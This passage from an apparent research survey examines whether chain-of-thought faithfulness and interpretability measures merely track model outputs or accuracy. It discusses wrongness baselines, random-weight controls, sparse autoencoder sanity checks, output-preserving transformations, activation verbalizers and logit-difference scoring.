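A model may also follow reasoning that it does not need. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its reasoning from whether the reasoning constrains what it writes next, and tests the second by inserting errors. On an easy question, a model might give the right answer without reasoning but still be misled by an error in its written steps. That reasoning would count as unfaithful under the same-answer rate. Lanham and colleagues themselves note that post-hoc reasoning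 can be faithful.

The R² of 0.74 means that accuracy predicts most of the differences in the score, so a higher unfaithfulness score for a more accurate model is weak evidence that its reasoning is less faithful. This does not prove that the score is invalid. The remaining 26% of the variance could be noise or real differences in faithfulness. The correlation compares whole models, so it cannot show whether a score picks out individual unfaithful chains.

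### Wrong answers as a baseline

Testing a score on individual chains requires a label for each chain. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label over 1,000 chains that four models generated about logic, mathematics, biology and general facts. The experts looked for signs of post-hoc reasoning and for steps with no real connection to the question or the answer. They discussed disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve. The experts could not observe the computation either, so their labels record visible signs, such as skipped steps.

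*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared existing metrics with a baseline that calls every wrong answer unfaithful. The baseline shows how well a metric could do by tracking correctness alone. It could not serve as a monitor because it needs an answer key. The table gives the number of chains in each category.

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
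|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

The wrongness baseline correctly classifies 69% of the unfaithful chains and 71% of the faithful ones. Because it gives a yes-or-no prediction, its AUROC is the average of these two figures, about 0.70. On the 633 chains for which every metric was available, the baseline scored 0.696 and the best metric 0.651. The baseline therefore did at least as well as any metric, but the interval for the 0.045 difference, −0.006 to 0.098, includes zero, so the study could not establish that the baseline did better than the best metric.

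The AUROC of 0.651 overstates how well that metric works. The metric removes each reasoning step in turn and averages the change in the probability of the answer, and a larger change is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning. Scored that way, its AUROC was 0.349, because unfaithful chains tended to score higher than faithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues got 0.651 by reversing the score after seeing the results. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover its answer when one step is missing, while a model justifying a predetermined answer cannot. This is plausible, and faithful chains with correct answers did have the lowest average score.

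The researchers also gave GPT-4o-mini each question and chain, without the correct answer, and asked it to rate how unfaithful the reasoning was. This judge scored 0.782 on all 1,303 labelled chains, compared with 0.703 for wrongness, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. But the judge read the same text as the human experts, which gave it an advantage in predicting their labels. Its higher score therefore does not show that it detects a mismatch between the text and the model's computation.

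The baseline's strength also depends on the version of the labels. In an earlier version, only 52% of the unfaithful chains had wrong answers. By the same calculation, a wrong answer would have predicted unfaithfulness with an AUROC of about 0.64. Those labels are no longer public, so Angdembay and colleagues could not test the metrics on them.

### Analysing correct and wrong answers separately

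Stratification means grouping data by the value of a confounding variable and analyzing each group separately. Within a group of correct answers, every chain has the same correctness, so the wrongness baseline has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A metric with a higher AUROC must be using something other than correctness. Unlike partial correlation, stratification does not assume a linear relationship, but it needs enough chains in each group. Other confounders, such as difficulty, can still vary within a group.

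The table shows the AUROCs that Angdembay and colleagues found. The judge's figures come from the full set of labelled chains, and the others come from the 633.

| Measure | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal, reversed | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| Change in answer probabilities from step to step, reversed | 0.626 | 0.659 | 0.481 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
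| Total number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Language-model judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

None of the metrics did detectably better than chance on wrong answers, although the groups were small enough to hide a modest effect. On correct answers they did slightly better than on the whole set. Correctness cannot explain any success within a group, so this result does not fit well with the claim by Angdembay and colleagues that metric-based detection largely reduces to predicting accuracy. The bigger problem for the step-removal metric is that it still has to be reversed, since it scored 0.333 on correct answers when used as intended.

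Chain length explains the result for unsupported steps. Longer chains contain more of them, and the proportion of unsupported steps was close to chance in both groups. Controlling for length barely changed the step-removal metric.

The judge's score fell on wrong answers but stayed above chance, so it was not just detecting errors. Hidden states may add some information on wrong answers. On 144 of them from Llama 3.1 8B, the judge scored 0.599, a probe scored 0.656, and the average of their standardised scores reached 0.699. But a trained combination reached only 0.666, and the probe's result on wrong answers from Qwen2.5 7B was not statistically significant.

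The experts probably knew which answers were wrong, which could have made them more likely to call the reasoning unfaithful. To avoid relying on their labels, Angdembay and colleagues took problems that a model had answered incorrectly and asked them again with a hint toward the correct answer, such as "I think the answer is B". They kept the chains in which the model switched to the correct answer without mentioning the hint, and compared them with chains from problems the model had solved without help.

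All the answers in this comparison were correct, and the step-removal metric again did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. However, the problems solved without help were probably easier, which alone could explain the result if models recover from a missing step more readily on easy problems. Some of the switches were also probably due to chance, because Llama solved 59% of the hinted problems when it retried them once without the hint.

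### When a score and its label share samples

A score can also appear to predict correctness because researchers calculated both from the same random samples. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) reports this problem in a preregistered attempt to reproduce an earlier result by Zhao. The study is about the correctness of answers rather than the faithfulness of reasoning, but the same problem could affect any score based on repeated sampling.

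The method stops a chain of thought after each step and has the model complete it five times. The entropy of the five answers measures how much they disagree. Zhao reported that chains are more often correct if this entropy never rises, and that the total drop in entropy makes no difference to correctness.

Cochran tested four models on two sets of mathematics problems and confirmed the first part. For Qwen2.5 7B, chains whose entropy never rose were correct 9.6 percentage points more often on the easier set and 27.5 points more often on the harder one. The total drop in entropy predicted correctness in most of the other settings but not in the one Zhao had tested. In all eight combinations of model and problem set, entropy at the final step predicted correctness with a higher AUROC than whether entropy ever rose.

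Cochran counted a problem as solved if the most common of the last five answers was correct, and calculated the final entropy from the same five answers. Suppose a model gets a problem right 60% of the time and otherwise gives various wrong answers. Five samples might all be right, which gives zero entropy and a correct majority. Another five might contain one right answer and four different wrong ones, which gives the highest possible entropy and no majority. The model and the problem are the same in both cases, so chance alone changed both the entropy and whether the problem was counted as solved.

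To measure the effect, Cochran reran 100 of the harder problems and scored the answer in the original chain instead of the majority answer. The two labels agreed on 85% of the problems. The table shows how the AUROCs changed.

| Measure | Majority answer as label | Chain's own answer as label |
|---|---|---|
| Final entropy | 0.772 | 0.698 |
| Number of times entropy rose | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| Whether entropy ever rose | 0.541 | 0.541 |

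Final entropy's advantage over guessing fell by about a quarter, and its advantage over the number of rises fell from 0.112 to 0.038. The correlation between the total drop and correctness changed less, from 0.350 to 0.315. These figures come from a single run on one model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

As with double dipping, the same chance variation enters the analysis twice. Drawing separate samples for the label would help, but adding more problems would not, because the score and the label would still share samples on each one.

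### Planting a hidden influence

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that there is no gold standard for faithfulness when the model's underlying reasoning is unknown. Existing metrics also disagree. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), training a model to improve on one metric did not consistently improve its scores on others. Researchers can partly make up for the lack of a standard by introducing a known influence on the model and checking whether a metric detects it.

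Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, did this for a new metric. A language model first identifies which earlier steps logically support each later step. The metric then estimates how strongly the model's predictions depend on those supporting steps and on the other earlier steps. Unfaithfulness is the share of this dependence that falls on the other steps. If a step's dependence is 8 units on its supporting steps and 2 units on the others, its unfaithfulness is 20%.

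Liu and colleagues gave models private information that they could use but must not mention. In one condition, the information was the model's own earlier answer with a claim that an expert considered it correct, which should mainly affect the answer step. In another, it was a list of subgoals, which should affect the whole chain. The table gives the average unfaithfulness for Qwen3-30B.

| Problems | Part scored | No private information | Endorsed answer | Subgoals |
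|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer step | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| MATH | Whole chain | 17.7% | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Answer step | 2.9% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Whole chain | 19.7% | 19.6% | 20.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answer step | 5.5% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole chain | 26.0% | 24.2% | 32.8% |

The results mostly match the predictions. Endorsing the answer raised unfaithfulness at the answer step but not over the whole chain, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the rise. The subgoals clearly raised the whole-chain score on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-step factual questions, but the rise on Omni-MATH-2 was less than two standard errors.

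This is better evidence of validity than a correlation with human labels, because the researchers knew what they had planted. But it doesn't establish what raised the score. The metric is a ratio, so it also rises if a model depends less on its supporting steps, perhaps because the prompt already contains the answer. In that case it would partly measure how much the model needs its reasoning, as the same-answer rate does. Planting irrelevant information would be a useful control. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes why this matters for another metric, based on making a model unlearn the content of a reasoning step. Unlearning irrelevant or shuffled content also changed that metric's scores substantially.

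The new metric does not consistently follow accuracy. Converted to AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, the answer-step results for Qwen3-30B were 0.44, 0.44 and 0.63 on the three problem sets, and the whole-chain results were 0.59, 0.57 and 0.41. But the answer-step score overlaps with output confidence. Its rank correlation with answer entropy ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and problem sets. The whole-chain score had no clear relationship with answer entropy, so it is less likely to be a proxy for the output.

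Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, designed a test that holds the answer constant. They changed what a model treats as true, usually by adding facts to its prompt. One version might treat Berlin as the capital of France and another London. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both should answer "no", but for different reasons. They then paired one version with each explanation and checked whether a metric scored the matching one higher. A metric that only tracked the accuracy of the model's answers would do no better than guessing, which succeeds half the time, because the model, question and answer are the same for both explanations.

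Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics, four of them based on work by Lanham and colleagues, on two models and four tasks. All seven often did no better than guessing. Metrics that measured changes in the answer's probability did better than those that recorded only whether the answer changed. The researchers wrote most of the explanations to fit the altered facts instead of using the models' own, so the metrics might perform differently on reasoning a model generates itself.

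## Random weights, matched outputs and no access to the model: three controls

Zaman and Srivastava held a model's answer fixed and changed what the model treated as true. Other controls change the model more drastically. Researchers can replace its trained weights with random numbers, transform its hidden states, or withhold its activations and see whether the task can be done without them. Only the hidden-state transformation leaves every output the same.

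### Random weights and random labels

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found points in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. For a trained network, the obvious control of this kind is the same architecture with random weights.

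Adebayo and colleagues introduced two checks for saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map is supposed to show which pixels mattered most to an image classifier's decision. In one test, the researchers randomized a trained network's weights and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests, but some maps still looked plausible when the weights were random.

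Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks for probes, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that only reads the model's answer can still be highly selective.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders have had more trouble with random networks than most methods. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct a hidden state as the sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction belongs to a unit called a latent, which researchers hope stands for one concept, such as legal language. An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers have a language model describe the texts that activate each one. They then compute an automated interpretability score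 by testing how well a model can use the description to predict where the latent is active.

For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. One had entirely new random weights, another kept the trained embeddings (the vectors the model starts from for each token), and the third was the Pythia model before its first training step. As a negative control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding.

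For the largest model, the AUROC curves of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the negative control was near chance. The scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models. Earlier studies of one-layer transformers and of models trained on chess games had also found clear differences between the two, so this failure does not always occur.

Latents in the random networks, the negative control, may score well because a given token always starts from the same vector, so a latent can learn to respond to that token. The score reflects how easily someone can describe a latent, so one that is active only on the word "Monday" gets a high score even though it merely repeats the input. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. This variety increased with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones.

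### Random parts inside the autoencoder

A newer test leaves the language model intact and randomizes the autoencoder instead. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values.
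- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only its threshold and its direction.

The soft-frozen version nearly matched full training. Its interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90, and it explained 79% of the variance in the hidden states, compared with 85%. The fully frozen versions explained only 58% and 60%. They came closer to full training on a test of how well a single latent identifies a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.50. The frozen decoder matched the fully trained autoencoder at 0.70, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65.

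Korznikov and colleagues conclude that common metrics cannot establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. The soft-frozen result is weaker support for this than it looks, because a direction can keep the required similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction at right angles to that point. In 2,304 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to a random one, so each latent could move a long way towards a real feature.

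A separate experiment avoids this problem. The researchers built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

Chance alone can also produce a match when there are enough latents. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, studied a metric that pairs each known factor with the code that correlates with it best. For codes made of pure noise, the score grows roughly as √(2 ln *m* / *n*), where *m* is the number of codes and *n* the number of samples. With the 73,728 latents of the Gemma autoencoders, that is about 0.47 for 100 samples and 0.15 for 1,000. Unlike pure noise, the frozen latents respond to the activations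 of a trained model, so even a random direction can pick up information that the model has computed.

### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

The same weakness affects methods that intervene on a network. In causal abstraction, researchers propose a simple algorithm and test whether a network implements it. One example uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named.

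To test it, the researchers need an alignment map, an invertible function that rearranges the hidden state so that certain entries hold the variable. They run the network on two sentences, copy those entries from one run to the other, undo the rearrangement and let the network finish. If the copied value differs from the one it replaces, the algorithm's answer changes to "Kristi". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

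*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions. The two main conditions are that each hidden state still identifies its input and that, for any desired output, each layer has a hidden state that produces it. An unrestricted map can then recover the input from the hidden state, compute the algorithm's variable and put it in the location that the test checks.

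The proof also assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover random networks, for which the evidence is experimental. With a flexible map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on the name task in randomly initialized Pythia models. Another task is to decide whether the vectors in two pairs are equal in both pairs or in neither. On that task, they reached over 80% in a small random network.

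The maps for the name task worked on new sentences but failed when the test sentences used names missing from the training set. They had apparently learned facts about particular names, which a test on new names would have revealed. Linear maps were nearly perfectly accurate only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance improved. A map restricted to being linear can therefore distinguish trained from random networks, but the restriction is justified only if networks store such variables linearly.

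### A significance test against random networks

The usual null hypothesis for a probe is that it does no better than guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replaces this with the hypothesis that the result could have come from a random network. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on *B* random ones, and calculates

p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (*B* + 1).

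Suppose a probe is 85% accurate on the trained network and reaches 85% or more on three of 100 random networks. Then p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible p is 0.0099 with 100 random networks and 0.048 with 20.

The paper applies the test, with 100 random networks each time, to three probing tasks.

| Task | Model | Result against guessing | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
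| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer far above | No layer distinguishable |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers above, with much smaller effects |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | About 100 standard deviations above | About 25 standard deviations above in the final layers |

In the task on places, the random networks kept their trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. The trained layers raised this figure slightly, while the random layers reduced it to about 38% by the last layer. Someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the layers with structure that was already in their input.

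A failed test does not show that the information is missing. Random layers pass on much of what the input contains, including many clues to a word's part of speech. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that BERT's other layers lack that information. The sentiment result could also still reflect a real effect, because the trained model's advantage over the random ones grew in the later layers.

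### Why an output proxy passes

Randomizing the weights changes the model's outputs as well as its hidden states, so a measure that only repeats the output will also change and pass the check. Heap and colleagues, for example, note that their random transformers predicted text very badly, with or without an autoencoder.

The invented figures below illustrate this for four yes-or-no questions. The "inner conviction score" from the start of the report equals the logit difference by definition. The "depth score" is computed from hidden states but depends only on prompt length.

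| Question | Correct answer | Conviction score, trained | Conviction score, random | Depth score, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2 | 0.3 | 12 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | −0.4 | 9 |
| 3 | No | −1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 4 | No | −3 | −0.6 | 7 |
| AUROC for "yes" | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The conviction score falls from perfect to chance, so it reflects something the network learned. But the logit difference reflects the same thing and falls in exactly the same way. The depth score fails the check because its AUROC is 0.75 in both networks.

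Comparison with a random-weight model can therefore identify measures that depend on the input, the architecture or the flexibility of the method, but, like Carmichael's shuffled labels, it cannot identify a measure that depends on the output. Partly trained checkpoints, another comparison that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests, also usually have different outputs from the final model.

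### Changing hidden states without changing outputs

A researcher can test whether a measure depends on the output by holding the output fixed and changing the hidden states. With a linear readout, the logits are *W* times the hidden state *h*. The researcher can replace *h* with *Ah*, where *A* is any invertible matrix, and *W* with *WA*⁻¹. The two changes cancel, so every logit stays the same.

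Take a model with a two-dimensional hidden state, a "yes" row of (1, 1) and a "no" row of (0, 1). Let *A* multiply the second entry of the hidden state by 5. The new rows are then (1, 0.2) and (0, 0.2).

| Prompt | Hidden state before | Hidden state after | Logits for yes and no, before and after | Norm before | Norm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, 5) | 3 and 1 | 2.24 | 5.39 |
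| B | (2, 2) | (2, 10) | 4 and 2 | 2.83 | 10.20 |
| C | (4, 1) | (4, 5) | 5 and 1 | 4.12 | 6.40 |

Before the change, prompt A's nearest neighbour is B, at a distance of 1, while C is 2 away. Afterwards B is 5 away and C is still 2 away, so C is the nearest neighbour. The prompt with the largest norm also changes, from C to B, although anyone using the model would notice no difference.

The conviction score stays at 2, 2 and 4 if the researcher computes it with the new rows. A probe that reads the second entry with a weight of 1 gives 1, 2 and 1 before the change and 5, 10 and 5 afterwards, but refitting it reduces the weight to 0.2 and restores the original values. An unregularized linear probe can always be refitted this way, so its accuracy cannot be used to detect the change. With a penalty on large weights, the accuracy could differ slightly.

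The same can be done at any layer if the next layer first undoes the transformation. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, studied how this freedom affects comparisons between models. He gave the same texts to ten models of several architectures, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, he measured the distance between its next-token distributions for every pair of texts. He then tested whether different models ranked the pairs in the same order, and repeated the comparison with distances between hidden states.

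The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for outputs, 0.62 for hidden states in the middle layer and 0.61 for those in the last layer. Picozzi then applied random transformations that stretched the hidden states unevenly but preserved the outputs. These steadily reduced agreement between hidden states, while agreement between outputs stayed constant to machine precision.

The algebra guarantees that the outputs stay the same, but distances between activations depend on coordinates that the model's behaviour does not determine. These coordinates are not random after training, because independently trained models would then be unlikely to reach an agreement of 0.62. Distances between hidden states may therefore reveal something about training, but a claim that two models "organise concepts alike" needs either evidence beyond matching distances or a measure that linear transformations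 do not change.

### Nearly identical outputs

Researchers cannot expect two separately trained models to give exactly equal outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) examines how far the conclusions for equal outputs still hold when outputs are only close. It restates the known theorem that if two models give the same probabilities on every input, their last hidden states are related by an invertible linear transformation, as in the example above. The theorem requires that the differences between a model's hidden states, and between its output rows, span the whole space. It does not apply to earlier layers.

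Nielsen and colleagues proved that this can fail when the outputs are only nearly equal. They measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the difference in log-probability between two distributions, averaged using the first distribution's probabilities. Two models can have an arbitrarily small divergence and still have hidden states that are far from linearly related.

A simplified version of their construction has four image classes and hidden states on a circle. One model places cats at 0°, dogs at 90°, cars at 180° and trucks at 270°. The other swaps dogs and cars. In both models, each output row has length 10 and points at the angle of its class, and each hidden state has length 1 and points at the angle of the correct class.

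Both models give a picture of a cat a probability of 0.9999 of being "cat". They differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.0001. One gives most of it to dogs and trucks, and the other gives most of it to cars and trucks. The divergence between the models is about 0.00045 nats, and it approaches zero as the rows get longer. Yet cats and dogs are next to each other in one model's representation and opposite each other in the other's, and no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other.

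Similarly, some classifiers that the researchers trained on CIFAR-10 performed about equally well but had quite different hidden states. The researchers also defined a stricter distance, based on how differences in log-probability vary across inputs and classes, and proved that models close by this measure must have similar hidden states. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks tended to be closer by this measure and to have more similar hidden states.

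Two models can therefore have equal accuracy, and even nearly equal probabilities, without having matched outputs. In the four-class example, the full set of logits still reveals the whole arrangement, because the logit for "dog" on a cat picture is 0 in one model and −10 in the other. Researchers who match only the probability of the top answer could mistake this difference for hidden information.

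### What a change in the measure proves

If a measure changes while every logit stays exactly the same, this proves that the measure is not a function of the outputs alone, with no need for statistics. The norm in the two-dimensional example changes in this way, but only because one entry was multiplied by 5, so the change does not show that the norm represents confidence, knowledge or anything else of interest.

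The measure may also still be an output proxy in practice. Suppose the norm predicts errors in the original model only because it correlates with confidence there. Stretching the hidden states would change the norm and might ruin its predictions, but its original success would still come from confidence. Stretching tests whether the output determines the measure by definition, not whether the two are correlated. Regression controls and output baselines address the correlation.

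A measure can also stay the same without being an output proxy. Suppose an early layer encodes an image's background colour and later layers discard it. A refitted linear probe will recover the colour equally well after any invertible linear transformation of that layer, even though the colour never reaches the output.

The transformation can also change an explanation that people want to interpret. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrote trained image classifiers as the difference between two networks with no negative weights. The rewriting relies on the identity

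max(*a* − *b*, 0) = max(*a*, *b*) − *b*.

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, the original unit outputs 0, while the rewritten one computes 5 − 5, which gives the same result but keeps two numbers where the original had only a zero. Saliency maps based on the rewritten version of one classifier located the relevant object better than a standard method did, scoring 0.65 compared with 0.58. Zimmermann and Loho also adjusted the gradients, so the rewriting alone does not account for the improvement. Still, the comparison shows that a saliency map can depend on how a function is written as well as on which function it is.

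A more informative experiment would compare two models that produce matched outputs but are known to compute them differently. If a measure detected the difference, we would know that it depends on more than the output, and we would also know what it responds to. Using an arbitrary linear transformation instead can establish only that the measure depends on more than the output.

### Describing activations without seeing them

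The last control tests whether a task requires the model's internals. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to methods that translate activations into words. These methods insert activations from a target model into a second language model, the verbalizer, which then answers a question about them. Patchscopes uses a single activation and usually no extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) uses the activations at every token and trains the verbalizer to answer questions about them.

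Earlier work had tested both on facts such as the currency of the United States. The target model reads text that mentions the country, and the verbalizer has to name the currency from the target model's activations. Li and colleagues added a baseline that receives the original text and the question but no activations. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
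|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes scored lowest even under a lenient rule. It produced one response for each layer of the verbalizer, and the researchers counted it as right if any response contained the correct answer.

The target and the verbalizer were the same model here, apart from LIT's extra training. The text-only baseline is therefore also an output baseline, because it consists of the model's answers to direct questions. On average, neither method revealed more than those answers did.

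The verbalizers still had to get the country from the activations, because the question does not name it. To test whether they were simply recovering the input, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the original text from the activations at layer 15, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary Llama model. The Llama model's average accuracy was 0.64, compared with 0.61 for LIT at the same layer, though LIT did better on questions about athletes. Recovering the input from the activations and answering from general knowledge is therefore enough to explain most of LIT's success.

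### Facts that only the target knows

Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people, then asked verbalizers about those people, to separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's. In one version of the biographies, each person's country, favourite food and other attributes suited their name. In a second, the researchers shuffled the attributes. In a third, they made up both the names and the attributes. The table shows average accuracy over six attributes for Llama.

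| Invented people | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes suit the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Everything made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the attributes suited the names, the verbalizers could get some answers right from stereotypes alone. LIT named the correct country 72% of the time with those attributes, but 3% of the time after they were shuffled. When the verbalizers were given activations from the model trained on shuffled attributes, their answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones that model had learned.

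The zeros in the last row may also be partly due to the activations. The researchers confirmed that the target had learned the made-up facts, but a model can store a fact without it being readable from the particular activations extracted. In a larger set of made-up people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute, a logistic probe on the target's activations was right only 18 to 38% of the time.

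The reverse experiment provides stronger evidence. Li and colleagues used an ordinary Llama, which had no information about the made-up people, as the target and trained the verbalizer on their biographies. A faithful description of the information in the target would contain none of those facts. Patchscopes still gave the attribute from the biographies 24 to 50% of the time, and LIT did so 12 to 45% of the time. Guessing from a short list could account for some of these answers, but none of them came from information in the target.

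### A model reading its own activations

Some researchers take a model's success at describing its own activations as a sign of introspection, especially if other models describe them less well. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works in its own coordinate system, while another model needs a translation first.

Li and colleagues' results fit this argument. When Ministral read Llama's activations through LIT, it scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six kinds of fact, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 when Llama read its own. Yet Ministral answered 68% of the same questions correctly from the text, so its low scores came from difficulty reading the activations rather than a lack of knowledge. The output-preserving transformations above explain why, since two models could behave identically and still be unable to read each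 other's hidden states.

Li and colleagues suggest a better benchmark, made of inputs on which the target and the verbalizer give different answers. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when given the target's activations, it must be using them. That would show that the answer didn't come from the verbalizer's own knowledge, but a researcher could also get it by asking the target. To show that a verbalizer reveals something hidden, the benchmark would need facts that are in the target's activations but not in its outputs.

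## Interventions scored by the change in logits

A probe shows what someone can decode from a hidden state, but not what the model does with it. To find that out, researchers change the model's activations and observe the effect, which gives causal evidence that probes cannot. But they usually score the effect by how much the logits change, so the result is still a measurement of the output.

### Patching, ablation and steering

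Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs: one on a normal prompt, one on a changed prompt that lacks the relevant information, and one that repeats either of these with a single component's activation taken from the other. Putting the changed run's activation into the normal run tests whether the behaviour depends on that component, and the reverse tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour.

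Ablation replaces an activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or its average over many prompts. Steering adds a vector to the hidden state, often the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of prompts, such as formal and informal ones.

The logit difference is a popular score because it registers effects too small to change the answer. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary". If an ablation cuts the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 4 to 1, the score shows a clear effect even though the model still answers "Mary". Such effects can be harder to see in probabilities. With only two options, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 increases the probability of the favoured answer from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising it from 4 to 6 increases the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998.

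### Recovered logit difference

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers believe performs a particular task. To test one, they keep the circuit intact, replace the activations in the rest of the model and measure how much of the logit difference remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, define the recovered share as

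f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

where *m* is the logit difference and the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. Suppose Mary's lead is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 in the empty circuit and 3.3 in the circuit under test. The circuit then recovers 2.8 of 3.5, or 80%.

A circuit can recover all of the average margin and still behave differently from the model, as in this invented example.

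| Prompt | Margin in the full model | Margin in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |

If the empty circuit has a margin of 0, the recovered share is 100%, even though the circuit gives the wrong answer on half the prompts. The average size of the gap on each prompt is 4, so reporting that average would reveal the mismatch.

### Causes and contents

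The output is the right thing to measure when a researcher wants to know what causes it. For example, a researcher who wants to know which components make a model answer "Mary" should measure how strongly the model prefers "Mary". The output is also the right thing to measure when the goal is to change the model's behaviour by steering.

Researchers err when they report the score as evidence of what a representation contains. Suppose patching one component cuts Mary's logit lead over John from 4 to 1. The component might hold the name "Mary", the fact that Mary comes first in the sentence, or only a tendency to favour the first name. To distinguish these possibilities, the researcher needs prompts on which they predict different results. The change in the lead also doesn't show whether the patch lowered Mary's logit by 3 or raised John's by 3.

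An intervention that doesn't change the logits is equally ambiguous. The hidden states that Fedzechkina and colleagues probed encoded the colours of background objects, but changing that information need not affect a "yes" or "no" answer to a question about a different object.

### How the score shapes the conclusion

Researchers use the recovered share for two purposes, so Mueller and colleagues split it into two scores. Both combine results from circuits of many sizes. The circuit performance ratio rewards a high recovered share, and the circuit-model distance penalises any departure from 100%.

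Suppose one component of a model works against the right answer. A circuit without it might recover 130% of the margin, while a circuit with it recovers 100%. The performance ratio ranks the first circuit higher, so it is useful for finding what helps the model succeed. For explaining everything the model does, the distance is useful because it ranks the second circuit higher.

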